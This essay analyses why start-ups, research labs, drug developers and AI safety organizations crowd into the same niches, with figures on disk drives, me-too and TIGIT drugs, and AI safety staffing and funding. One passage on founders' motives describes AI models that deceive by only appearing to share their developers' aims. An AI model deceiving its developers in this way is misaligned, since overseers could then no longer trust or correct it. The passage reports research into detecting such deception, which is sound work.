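Competition discourages newcomers only if they and their investors take it into account. In the early 1980s, investors overfunded American start-ups that made hard disk drives and drove the industry's stock market value to a level it could not sustain. Share prices then collapsed, and many of the weaker companies went out of business or merged. *Capital Market Myopia* (Sahlman and Stevenson, 1985) uses this case to show how investments that make sense individually can be disastrous together. From 1956 to 1990, 138 firms entered the industry and 103 of them failed.

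Suppose, as a simplified example, that a start-up costs 25 to build and will be worth 100 if it captures a tenth of the market and nothing otherwise. An investor meets a capable team with a good design and gives it a 50 percent chance of success. The investment is then worth 50, or twice its cost. But at most ten companies can each hold a tenth of the market. If investors finance 50 start-ups on the same reasoning, at most one in five can succeed, so the average start-up is worth at most 20, less than the 25 it cost to build.

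These investors need not have copied one another, and each may be right that the team it backs is capable. Their mistake is to estimate that team's chance of success as though nobody else were financing similar teams. Sahlman and Stevenson argue that investors in disk drives could have foreseen the problem, because the necessary data were available before the collapse.

They also argue that the high valuations depended largely on the "greater fool theory", which holds that an overpriced share is worth buying if someone else will pay even more for it. An investor who believes this may have known how many competitors there were and still invested, hoping to sell in time. Better information about crowding might not deter such an investor, though it would help one who had overlooked the other start-ups.

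The amount of money available also matters. In *Short-Term America Revisited?*, Gompers and Lerner compare venture capital to commodities such as oil, because shifts in supply and demand determine how much venture funds raise and what their investors earn. If investors suddenly become more willing to supply money, many similar start-ups may get funding at once.

Investors can lose heavily on an industry without the investment being a waste for society. Bygrave, Lange and colleagues revisited the industry 15 years later in *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength* (2000). Only a handful of the start-ups had survived, but they and IBM dominated the world market. Sahlman and Stevenson had worried that the episode would harm American competitiveness, but it evidently did no permanent harm in this industry. However, fewer start-ups might have produced the same winners for less money.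 Justifying the extra investment would require showing that investors could not have identified the eventual survivors earlier, or that competition from the failed companies made the survivors better.

Disk-drive investors learned of their mistake from falling share prices. Philanthropic funders of research have no such signal, so they might overfund a niche for longer.

### Resemblance without imitation

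A field can become more uniform even if no founder copies anyone and no investor miscounts, because some organizations produce more successors than others. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) models this process among research groups. Successful groups train students who start their own groups and tend to work as their advisers did, so a style of research can spread by a kind of natural selection.

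Her simulations start with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative lab succeeds at 80 percent of its projects and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risk-taking lab earns between 2 and 20 units for each success, depending on the simulation, but risk-taking labs succeed less often, and their success rates vary widely. In one typical setting, about a third of them never succeed, and the best succeed 18 percent of the time.

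In each round, every lab tries a project. The computer then picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit produces a new lab with the same attitude to risk. No lab changes its attitude to risk or looks at what other labs are doing. O'Connor ran each version 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds.

O'Connor found that selection does not always favour conservative labs, even when their projects earn more on average. When a risky success was worth 10 units, risk-taking labs initially earned an average of 0.5 per round and conservative labs 0.8, yet each style took over about equally often. This is because only the most successful labs produce successors, and risk-taking labs are more likely to be at the very top as well as the very bottom.

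Stronger competition helped the risk-takers for the same reason. When the computer chose each new lab's parent from a larger sample, only the very best labs reproduced. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor's result is compatible with his suggestion, because competition may make individual scientists more cautious while also helping the boldest successful labs to spread. She adds that her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly, which could favour dependable projects.

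Conservative labs gain the advantage when risk-takers cannot pass on their success. A student who has learned to describe new species of salamander can describe more of them, but Einstein's students could not easily repeat what he did. O'Connor modeled this by letting the students of risk-taking labs draw a new chance of success instead of inheriting their adviser's.

Suppose a risky success is worth 7 units. The best risk-taking lab, with an 18 percent chance of success, earns an average of about 1.26 units per round, well above the conservative labs' 0.8. A student who inherits that chance can expect the same. One who must draw a new chance can expect only about 0.36, and the successful lineage usually ends there. In her simulations with this reward, conservative labs tended to take over when success was hard to pass on, and risk-takers did better the more reliably their students inherited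 it.

Paying more for risky successes helps a bold group grow and place its students, but this remedy is less effective if the students cannot repeat the group's success. A funder might do more by supporting the students while they look for promising projects of their own.

O'Connor presents the model as a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows that a process could produce an outcome without showing that it has. The simulated labs cannot change their style, and conservative labs never train risk-takers. Conservative work is not always crowded, since a cautious group may have its niche to itself. But the mechanism could apply to any field where people learn at one organization and leave to found another. Methods that are easy to teach would spread, and new organizations would resemble the ones where their founders trained.

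This process and imitation both leave a field full of similar groups, so a list of existing organizations isn't enough to tell them apart, but records of those that closed would help. If founders once started many unusual groups that shut down or never trained another founder, selection probably played a part. If the groups were already similar when they were founded, the cause must have acted earlier, through funders, training, imitation or well-founded agreement about what to do.

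## When does a late, similar entrant add value?

A new organization may be worth having even if it closely resembles existing ones. The drug industry has the best records on this question, because companies patent compounds early and register their trials, so outsiders can see who started when. Critics have complained of "me-too" drugs since about the 1960s. The term usually means a drug that has a similar chemical structure to one already on the market, or the same mechanism of action, so it covers both imitations and drugs that lost a race to market. Either kind can add value by improving on the first drug, but only those that lost the race were also backups in case the first one failed.

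### Copies or losers of a race?

In *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, DiMasi and Paquette (2004) examined 72 classes of similar drugs whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998. They found 235 later drugs in these classes and checked how far each had progressed in development when regulators approved the first drug in its class.

| First drug in class approved | Later drugs already tested in humans | Later drugs already in final (phase III) trials |
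|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

In the 1960s, most me-too drugs could have been copies of a proven success, but by the 1990s hardly any of those in the data could have been. DiMasi and Faden added patent histories in 2011 and also concluded that the development of these drugs looks more like a race than imitation.

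The latest figures probably exaggerate the change. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and DiMasi and Paquette counted only drugs approved by 2003. A company that started from scratch after a rival's drug was approved in 1997 would probably have finished too late to be counted. DiMasi and Paquette reply that few companies would still want to enter a class that already had several competitors. The 67 percent figure for the late 1980s is more reliable, because imitators of those drugs had at least 14 years to appear. A later study of 40 classes, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, has the same weakness. It found that 66 percent of later drugs had reached human trials in classes that opened between 1998 and 2011, but 90 percent in those that opened from 2005 onwards.

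Starting before a rival's approval also doesn't mean starting independently, since patents and early results become public years earlier. Even lovastatin, the first approved statin, was a follower. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) describes how Merck based it on compactin, a compound that the Japanese company Sankyo had tested in animals and abandoned. The best evidence of a true race comes from Tufts CSDD (2009), the research center where DiMasi works. It found that since the early 1990s, nearly one in three follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the first drug approved in their class did, so their developers can't have been copying that drug's clinical results.

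Drug companies provide some of the center's funding, and their trade association helped pay for the 2011 study. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the distinction between breakthrough and me-too drugs means little and, to a lesser extent, about the dates.

### Why free entry can bring in too many firms

Even companies that start independently can be too numerous. Mankiw and Whinston compared the number of firms that enter a market freely with the number a planner would choose. The planner can limit entry but can't control what firms charge afterwards. Each firm pays a fixed cost to set up. When one more firm joins N others, the total value to firms and buyers changes by approximately

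W′(N) = π + N(P − c)(dq/dN) + V.

Here π is the entrant's profit after paying its set-up cost, P is the price, and c is the cost of making one more unit. The term dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output, which is negative when the entrant takes customers from them. V is the part of buyers' benefit from greater variety that the entrant can't collect in its price.

Firms keep entering until π reaches zero. If all products are identical, V is also zero, so the last firm to enter reduces the total whenever the price exceeds c and existing firms lose sales. Too many firms then enter, except that the number of firms must be whole, which can leave the market at most one firm short. If V is large enough, too few enter. This always happens in one standard model of demand for variety, but in other examples that Mankiw and Whinston give, business stealing always outweighs variety, so too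 many enter.

The excess can be large. In their example with identical products and a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. In the seven-firm case, suppose the market could produce at most 100 in value before set-up costs. Each firm's set-up cost is then 3.1. The seventh firm earns 3.1 from its sales, so it just breaks even and is willing to enter. Buyers gain another 3.1 from lower prices, but the six existing firms lose 5.7. The seventh firm therefore adds only about 0.5 in total value, much less than its set-up cost of 3.1.

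A common argument for me-too drugs is that they lower prices, but in this example, most of what buyers gain comes out of the earlier firms' profits. A planner who cared more about patients than shareholders might still welcome the seventh firm. If set-up costs are close to zero and firms have little power over prices, the waste is small no matter how many firms enter.

It is hard to measure how much buyers value variety. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999) estimated that excess entry in 135 American radio markets cost 40 percent of the industry's revenue, leaving out the value to listeners. But the number of stations would have been right if listeners valued an extra hour of listening at more than three times the 4.5 cents that advertisers paid for it. Nobody had observed that value, so the markets could have been badly overcrowded or about right.

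### Twenty-one companies and one target

Many companies recently developed cancer drugs against the same target, TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, including those that attack tumours. Drugs that block another restraint, the PD-1 pathway, had already transformed cancer treatment, and animal studies suggested that blocking both would work better. By late 2019, at least six major drugs against TIGIT were in development, according to *Novel immune checkpoint targets*.

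In 2020, a mid-stage trial called CITYSCAPE seemed to confirm the idea. Patients with advanced lung cancer received a PD-1-pathway drug with either Roche's TIGIT drug tiragolumab or a placebo. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* (Smail, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reports that tumours responded in 31 percent of patients who received both drugs and 16 percent of those who received the placebo. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 5.4 months with both drugs and 3.6 months with the placebo. By September 2021, 15 companies were developing drugs against TIGIT, according to *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer*.

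Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026), in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, counted 30 TIGIT drugs from 21 companies. Between May 2016 and September 2025, nearly 49,000 patients enrolled in 220 trials, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025, no regulator had approved any of the drugs, and companies had given up on eight of them after enrolling nearly 15,000 patients in the trials.

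The late-stage trials failed in lung, liver and stomach cancer, among others. Smail and colleagues describe one major exception, in a type of oesophageal cancer, where adding tiragolumab helped patients live longer.

### Why the drugs failed together

Most of the thirty drugs depended on the same assumptions, so they offered fewer than thirty independent chances of success. If blocking TIGIT adds little once a patient is taking a PD-1-pathway drug, every combination of the two is likely to fail. Smail and colleagues think blocking TIGIT may often add little, because TIGIT and PD-1 suppress the same activating receptor on immune cells.

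The late-stage trials were also alike. Most began soon after CITYSCAPE and added a TIGIT drug to a standard treatment. Few tried to identify in advance which patients would benefit, beyond measuring a marker already used for PD-1-pathway drugs. Several programs based their expected benefit on CITYSCAPE, a relatively small trial that may have overstated it, so an error in that estimate would have affected them all.

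Shared assumptions can greatly reduce the value of an additional drug. Zhang and colleagues give a failure rate of 95 percent for cancer drugs, so suppose that each drug has a 5 percent chance of approval. If the drugs fail independently, each new one adds substantially to the chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose that the drugs share a target with a 10 percent chance of being sound, and that each drug has a 50 percent chance of approval if it is. A single drug still has a 5 percent chance, but additional drugs soon add almost nothing, because the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 10 percent.

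| Number of drugs | Chance of at least one approval, independent failures | Chance of at least one approval, shared target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 10.0% |

Thirty drugs lead to 1.5 approvals on average in both columns. But if they all share a target, there is a 90 percent chance that none is approved and a 10 percent chance that about 15 similar drugs are, most of which patients would hardly need.

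This comparison favours spreading out because it assumes that 29 other targets were as promising as TIGIT, and in 2020 few may have been. The trials also differed from one another, and the one clear success came from trying tiragolumab in another cancer. Testing more diseases may therefore have been worth more than developing another antibody for lung cancer.

### Did the companies herd?

Zhang and colleagues define herding as five or more companies competing to develop drugs against the same target. TIGIT easily meets this definition, but counting companies shows only that they have clustered around a target.

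The entry dates suggest several motives. Companies that entered before 2020 could not have been reacting to CITYSCAPE, and may have drawn the same conclusion from the same laboratory findings. DiMasi and Paquette expected this to become more common as companies moved from random screening of compounds to designing drugs for known targets. Companies that entered after CITYSCAPE may have imitated Roche, but they could also have judged the published trial results for themselves. To show that a company herded, we would need its internal forecasts, or evidence that it ignored its own unfavourable results.

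Reaching a threshold of five companies doesn't establish waste either. In the shared-target example, the fifth drug adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an approval. That might be worth paying for in a common fatal disease with no treatment, but not in one that already has several good drugs.

### The case for parallel bets

Similar projects are most useful as backups when nobody knows which version will work. If a target is sound but each drug has a 50 percent chance of working, a single company would fail half the time. Three independent attempts would all fail one time in eight. DiMasi and Paquette add that even an approved drug may later prove harmful and leave the market, and patients would then need an alternative.

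Some people have proposed requiring that a new drug be compared with the best existing one before approval, to discourage me-too drugs. One argument against this proposal is that companies can't know at the start who will finish first, so a rule that penalizes companies that finish later would also reduce the number of backups.

Parallel work can also give an answer sooner. Four three-year trials take 12 years if run one after another, but only three if run together. When they run together, though, no trial can benefit from the failure of an earlier one. OncoDaily, a cancer news site, counted 12 late-stage trials of tiragolumab begun in quick succession on limited early evidence, and asked whether a more staggered approach would have spared thousands of patients. The case for speed is strongest when delay does serious harm and a failed trial does little.

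A later version may be better than the first. About a third of the follow-on drugs in DiMasi and Paquette's data received a priority rating from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which means the agency expected them to improve on existing treatments. In 57 percent of the classes, at least one follow-on drug received this rating. About one in five of the priority-rated drugs was the fourth follow-on or later. In the later Tufts study, more than half of the follow-on drugs received the rating, according to the trade publication Pharmafile. These ratings are forecasts the FDA uses to organize its own work, so they are only indirect evidence of how much patients gained.

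The evidence on prices is also indirect. DiMasi and Paquette cite a study of 20 drugs that entered existing classes between 1995 and 1999. At launch, these drugs cost on average 26 percent less than the most expensive drug in their class, but this doesn't show whether the earlier drugs became cheaper in response. Faster competition may also discourage companies from developing the first drug in a new class. The median time that the first drug had no competitor in its class fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s.

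Finally, repeated trials can show whether a result was a fluke. One failure of tiragolumab might have been due to that antibody or that trial. Failures with other companies' antibodies made it more likely that the problem lay in the target or in how everyone was using it. A tenth similar failure adds much less evidence than a second.

LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a venture investor's defence of crowding, argues that patients gain from the competition even when most investors lose money. The investor has an interest in that conclusion, but concedes that crowding takes money from neglected diseases, spreads scarce managers too thinly and may put too many patients in trials of drugs unlikely to help them. Liu also describes benefits to patients in *Jia Jenny Liu on ‘Herding’ in Oncology Drug Development*. Some of her team's patients with rare cancers and no other real options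 joined early trials of combined immunotherapies and are now in lasting remission. But she warns that nearly identical programs are using up the capacity to run trials.

### What else could the money have done?

To judge these benefits, we need to know what a company gives up when it makes a me-too drug. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) compares the chemical structure of each new drug candidate with those of earlier candidates. Its similarity score is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number found in either, so it runs from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). A drug is novel if its score against its closest predecessor is low. The early statin Mevacor scored 0.25 against its closest predecessor, while the later Zocor scored 0.82 against Mevacor. The paper counts only predecessors that had already reached human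 trials, so that two companies racing to develop similar molecules are not treated as imitating each other.

Drugs that were one standard deviation more novel were 24 percent less likely to win FDA approval. Yet their patents were worth about 10 percent more, judging by how the company's share price moved when the patents were granted. Investors knew the drugs might fail, so this is evidence that novel drugs were better investments on average despite the risk.

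Krieger and colleagues then examined why companies did not develop more of them. A 2003 US law extended public insurance to prescription drugs for the elderly. The companies that gained most already sold drugs to older people and had many years of protection from competition left on those drugs. Krieger and colleagues compared them with companies that had similar shares of elderly customers and similar protection overall, but whose longest protection was on other drugs.

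The companies that gained most developed more novel drugs, with no clear increase in me-too drugs. Many of the new drugs were for children and young adults, so the companies were not just responding to demand from the elderly. Companies with little cash beforehand reacted most strongly, which suggests that fear of running short of money had kept them from taking worthwhile risks, much as a cautious funder might.

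The results rely on chemical structure, which is an imperfect guide to what a drug does. Crestor and Lipitor are structurally different by this measure, but doctors often prescribe them interchangeably. The main analysis also covers only small molecules, whereas the TIGIT drugs are antibodies, although Krieger and colleagues found a similar response to the windfall when they included larger molecules and measured the novelty of targets. Finally, the results measure a patent's value to its owner, which can differ from its value to society. A me-too drug's patent may be valuable partly because the drug will take sales from earlier ones, in which case the 10 percent understates the advantage of novelty. But patent value also leaves out what patients gain from lower prices, which has the opposite effect.

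Companies may also neglect what others learn from a novel drug. Frankel and colleagues traced each drug candidate's chemical successors and found that novel candidates led to more revenue from later drugs, even though they failed more often. Most of that revenue came from the successors of candidates that had failed. Companies were more reluctant to develop novel drugs where competition was intense, perhaps because rivals would collect more of the benefit. Crowding in one area may therefore discourage the projects that would open up another.

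### A test for a late entrant

A late entrant can add value by succeeding where everyone else fails, or by improving on a predecessor that succeeds. The six-team example allowed only for the first. The niche is crowded if these two contributions add up to less than the team would achieve elsewhere.

For example, suppose three teams are working on a problem whose solution is worth 100, and each has a 40 percent chance of success. A fourth team has the same chance but uses a similar method. It has a 5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed and a 35 percent chance of succeeding along with at least one other, in which case its improvements are worth 10. Its expected contribution is therefore 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. If it would add 10 in another niche, it should go there. If its method failed independently of the others, its chance of being the only one to succeed would rise to 8.6 percent. It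 would then add 11.8 and should stay.

To judge how closely a newcomer's risk of failure is correlated with that of the existing teams, a funder can list the assumptions those teams depend on and check how many the newcomer shares. A different name, staff or product doesn't help if the central assumption is the same. If an existing team will soon test that assumption, waiting for the result may be better than funding the newcomer or turning it down now.

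Claims of improvement need a direct comparison with the best predecessor. A founder's confidence is poor evidence, since LifeSciVC's essay reports that its writer has never heard an entrepreneur propose a second-in-class product. It usually takes five to ten years after a biotech start-up forms to learn whether its drug is any better, according to the essay. In fields where results come faster, a funder could start with a small grant for the comparison alone.

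The hardest part to estimate is what the team would otherwise do. Specialists may have little to offer in another niche, so a modest contribution in a crowded one could be the best use of their skills. But the evidence from drug companies suggests that capable teams sometimes choose me-too projects when they cannot risk failure. A funder could ask what the team would work on if its salaries were secure for several years.

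## What do counts of AI safety organizations and funders show?

AI safety has no equivalent of the drug industry's patents and trial registers, so the evidence on who chose which topic comes mostly from lists compiled by people in the field. One public list, from September 2025, covers technical organizations, meaning those that study AI systems rather than work on policy or advocacy. Each of its 70 entries gives the organization's founding year, a category and an estimate of its full-time staff. The estimates add up to 645 staff.

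Thirty of these entries date from 2023 to 2025.

| Category on the list | New entries | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Evals | 3 | 100 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 |
| Safety of large language models | 6 | 20 |
| AI security | 4 | 18 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | 20 |
| Eight other categories, one entry each | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 243 |

Newcomers cluster in interpretability by number of organizations, but in evals by number of staff. Evals groups make up a tenth of the new organizations but employ 41 percent of the staff. Interpretability has more than twice as many new organizations as evals, with about two-thirds as many people.

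The three evals entries are METR and Apollo Research, which are independent research groups, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has 50 of the 100 evals staff, and without it evals would have fewer people than interpretability. Herding among newcomers would involve several founders each choosing the same topic, so one large institute set up by a government is not an example of it.

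All three evals entries date from 2023, though METR arguably started earlier. It grew out of a project called ARC Evals, which began in 2022 according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026. Of the 20 entries from 2024 and 2025, six are under interpretability and none are under evals.

### How much depends on the labels

The list puts each organization in one category, although many do several kinds of work. Palisade Research, Gray Swan and Virtue AI are under AI security, but *A genealogy of AI safety* describes them as a cluster of "AI-security and evaluation shops". Transluce is under interpretability, but it also investigates how AI models behave. Moving these four to evals would more than double the number of organizations in that category.

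| Way of counting | Evals: entries | Evals: staff | Interpretability: entries | Interpretability: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded 2023–25, original categories | 3 | 100 | 7 | 65 |
| The same without AISI | 2 | 50 | 7 | 65 |
| Three security groups moved to evals | 6 | 112 | 7 | 65 |
| Transluce moved to evals as well | 7 | 127 | 6 | 50 |
| Founded 2024–25 only, original categories | 0 | 0 | 6 | 57 |
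| All founding years, original categories | 3 | 100 | 10 | 122 |

In the last row, interpretability also leads in staff, but only because of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The compiler put all of Anthropic's 40 listed safety staff under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including one for interpretability and one for alignment evals. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 people.

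Arb Research avoided some of this trouble by sorting its review by research agenda instead of by organization. But the review leaves out general capability evals, so it can't show how many people work on evals. Arb also estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour through training. That is nearly as many as the 620 staff at all the active organizations on the 2025 list. If we counted them all as AI safety researchers, neither evals nor interpretability would be the topic with the most people.

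### What the lists miss

Readers of the 2025 list objected that it undercounts the field. Many people who work on AI safety belong to university groups or to organizations that don't describe their work as AI safety. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organizations and then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers, so the figures are rough. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

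Chinese groups are nearly absent, apart from one at Peking University. This is a serious gap. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026. The article adds that Chinese research groups are concentrated in universities, where a search for safety organizations could easily overlook them.

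The list also misses some evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which assesses how outsiders check the leading AI companies, names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialized private evaluators, but the last two are not on the list. A count of independent organizations leaves out the evaluations that AI companies run themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, and found that the developers had carried out 68 percent of the 519 evaluations it traced.

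The list ends in September 2025, so it also misses groups that started later that year. *A genealogy of AI safety* is more recent and records 24 foundings in 2024 and 7 in 2025, compared with 15 and 5 on the list. It also includes non-technical organizations, and it cautions that the number of recorded events partly reflects how much effort went into collecting them. The drop in 2025 could mean that fewer people started organizations or that many new ones were still hard to find.

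The database may not be an independent check either, because the six interpretability groups it names from the 2024 wave are the same six that are on the list.

Some entries are already out of date. The list still shows Timaeus as an interpretability group with eight staff, but Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organization, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Resolution has received a $160 million grant.

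*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find every AI safety organization and estimate its staff and spending. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, paid for the work and was expected to publish the results later that year. According to the notes, even a thorough count is uncertain because the same person may hold positions at several organizations, and many organizations spend only part of their time on AI. One program for young researchers puts an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its money and effort into AI risk, and it isn't obvious how many of its staff to include.

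Counting papers avoids some of these problems but gives a very different result. An automated search of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 identified 2,328 on AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and only 55 about evals of dangerous capabilities. The gap exaggerates the difference in effort, because evaluators often publish reports instead of conference papers. Still, it suggests that academic researchers work on interpretability much more than on these evals. Most academic safety research also comes from outside the field's dedicated organizations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organization or funder.

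### Who pays

Data on money are better than data on staff because many funders publish their grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. They include Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Manifund is one of the smaller funders and runs a platform where anyone can propose a project. These are its figures as of November 2026, in millions of dollars.

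| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and expects to provide 54 percent in 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders together expect to give more than five times as much as in 2025. The largest increases come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors.

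Many of these figures are guesses. Manifund got the $409 million by adding up the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which is for global catastrophic risks in general. It does not know how much Coefficient Giving gave in unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field in 2025. Using that figure would lower Coefficient Giving's share only from 72 to 69 percent.

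The 2026 estimates are less certain. An earlier version of the bulletin put Longview's expected giving at $350 million, but the current one puts it at $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. Its program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If the foundation gave nothing to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total would be 62 percent.

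The totals also mix commitments with payments. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but some of that will pay for work in later years. Its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. The jump in 2026 therefore overstates how much grantees can spend that year.

Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Another listed fund passes some of its money through Manifund. Manifund doubts that this overlap changes the overall picture much.

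Funders listed in separate rows can also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Adding that to Coefficient Giving's total raises the share from 54 to about 56 percent.

The bulletin's omissions matter more. It covers mainly philanthropy, so its totals leave out most government spending, investment in start-ups and the AI companies' own safety budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. It also concluded that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, but its records of individual grants are too incomplete to support that conclusion. The grants it recorded total about $335 million for 2024 through mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

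A funder's share of all philanthropic money is also a poor guide to its share of any one niche. Half of the evals staff on the 2025 list work for the British government, while several of the interpretability groups are start-ups that can raise money from investors. In evals, at least, the money does seem to come from few sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for outside evaluators was concentrated among a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, significantly more than would be expected by chance. Some evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped to test.

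Grants by topic provide the strongest sign of clustering in evals, although the best available figures are old. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* examined the 2024 technical AI safety grants listed in Open Philanthropy's public database that October. Evals and benchmarks received 68 percent of the $28 million total, but the author sorted most grants by name alone and expected mistakes. The funder now reports $168 million for 2024, which includes security and field-building. If none of the added money went to evals, their share of the larger total would be about 11 percent. Open Philanthropy remained interested in evals in 2025, when it invited proposals, including from people who wanted to start new organizations.

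### From clustering to crowding

The counts show that newcomers have clustered in evals when measured by staff, and in interpretability when measured by number of organizations. These sources don't measure what one more team would add, so they can't show whether either topic is crowded.

The categories are also broader than niches. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that private evaluators often focus on particular risks. A group that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may compete with METR for grants, but neither could easily do the other's work.

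The system cards suggest there is room for more outside evaluators. They cite an average of about seven evaluations each, and only about two of those come from outside the company. If the existing outside evaluators are too busy to do more, another team could add a great deal.

But developers decide which evaluators get access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that only a few developers take part in outside assessments, and that they do so voluntarily. If access limits how much evaluation gets done, a new evaluator may only take a place that an existing one would have filled, and the niche could be crowded even with very few teams. Records of how often evaluators turn down developers' requests, and how often developers refuse evaluators access, would help show whether the work is limited by a shortage of evaluators or by access.

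## Which models fit AI safety, and on what evidence?

The counts show which topics new organizations took up but not why their founders chose them. The evidence on motives is mostly what founders, funders and critics say about themselves and one another, often on online forums and often with money or a reputation at stake.

### Did founders follow one another?

If an informational cascade drew founders into a niche, the later ones would have had doubts about it but joined anyway because of who was already there. Newcomers would also keep arriving until they had some public reason, perhaps a weak one, to go elsewhere.

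Founders describe their choices differently. Apollo Research, one of the evals groups on the 2025 list, argued in its launch announcement that deception by AI models plays an important part in many catastrophic scenarios. A deceptive model only appears to share its developers' aims. Apollo thought detecting deception in real models was the largest and most tractable step towards solving the problem, and planned to work on evals and interpretability.

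Kitcher's chemists also chose by importance and the chance of success. Other founders who accepted Apollo's argument could have chosen the same niche without copying anyone. But founders need their announcements to attract staff and donors, so they would be unlikely to admit in them that they had followed the crowd.

Evals may also attract newcomers because they are easy to start. Evals researchers tell beginners that the work takes less background knowledge than many other topics and that they can contribute early. That would lead many people to choose evals independently, much as a rise in interest rates leads many funds to sell shares.

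The 2025 list is evidence against a long cascade into evals, because it shows no new evals groups after 2023, although that depends on how it sorts groups. New interpretability groups kept appearing, so a cascade there is possible, but newcomers can judge interpretability researchers' published methods and results for themselves.

The best hint of deference concerns a topic that people avoided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of AI safety, promoted mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason, and later more or less declared defeat. One researcher who works on similar theory believes that many people then wrote off the whole approach. If so, those who had never examined the mathematics were deferring to MIRI. But this is one person's impression, and MIRI's lack of success was itself evidence about the approach.

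### Do visible results decide who stays?

Career rewards would lead newcomers, especially junior ones, to prefer topics where they can show results quickly. People connected with the training program MATS describe this kind of pressure. In the discussion of Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), one mentor wrote that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with clear outputs, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor had started choosing fellows who would be happy to think for the whole program. An applicant new to AI said that mentors who offered that freedom were very hard to find, because most seemed to want to test specific hypotheses.

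Fellows also compete for money to stay on after the first three months. Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that it had accepted 75 percent of the previous group for a six-month extension, so the pressure might not be great.

These accounts support the career-reward model for researchers, but founders may face different incentives. Kidd argues that AI safety gives researchers more status and pay than people who build organizations, which discourages talented people from founding them. He is a founder himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that founding an organization already brings high status, at least once the organization has some momentum. He thinks founding is hard because founders must constantly make difficult judgements and get little feedback when they are wrong.

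Low status would reduce the number of founders in every niche, but it wouldn't explain why they choose the same ones. Nanda's explanation might account for both the small number of founders and their choice of the same niches. He recommends that founders first gain experience in the field, and experience is easiest to get in niches where somebody already works.

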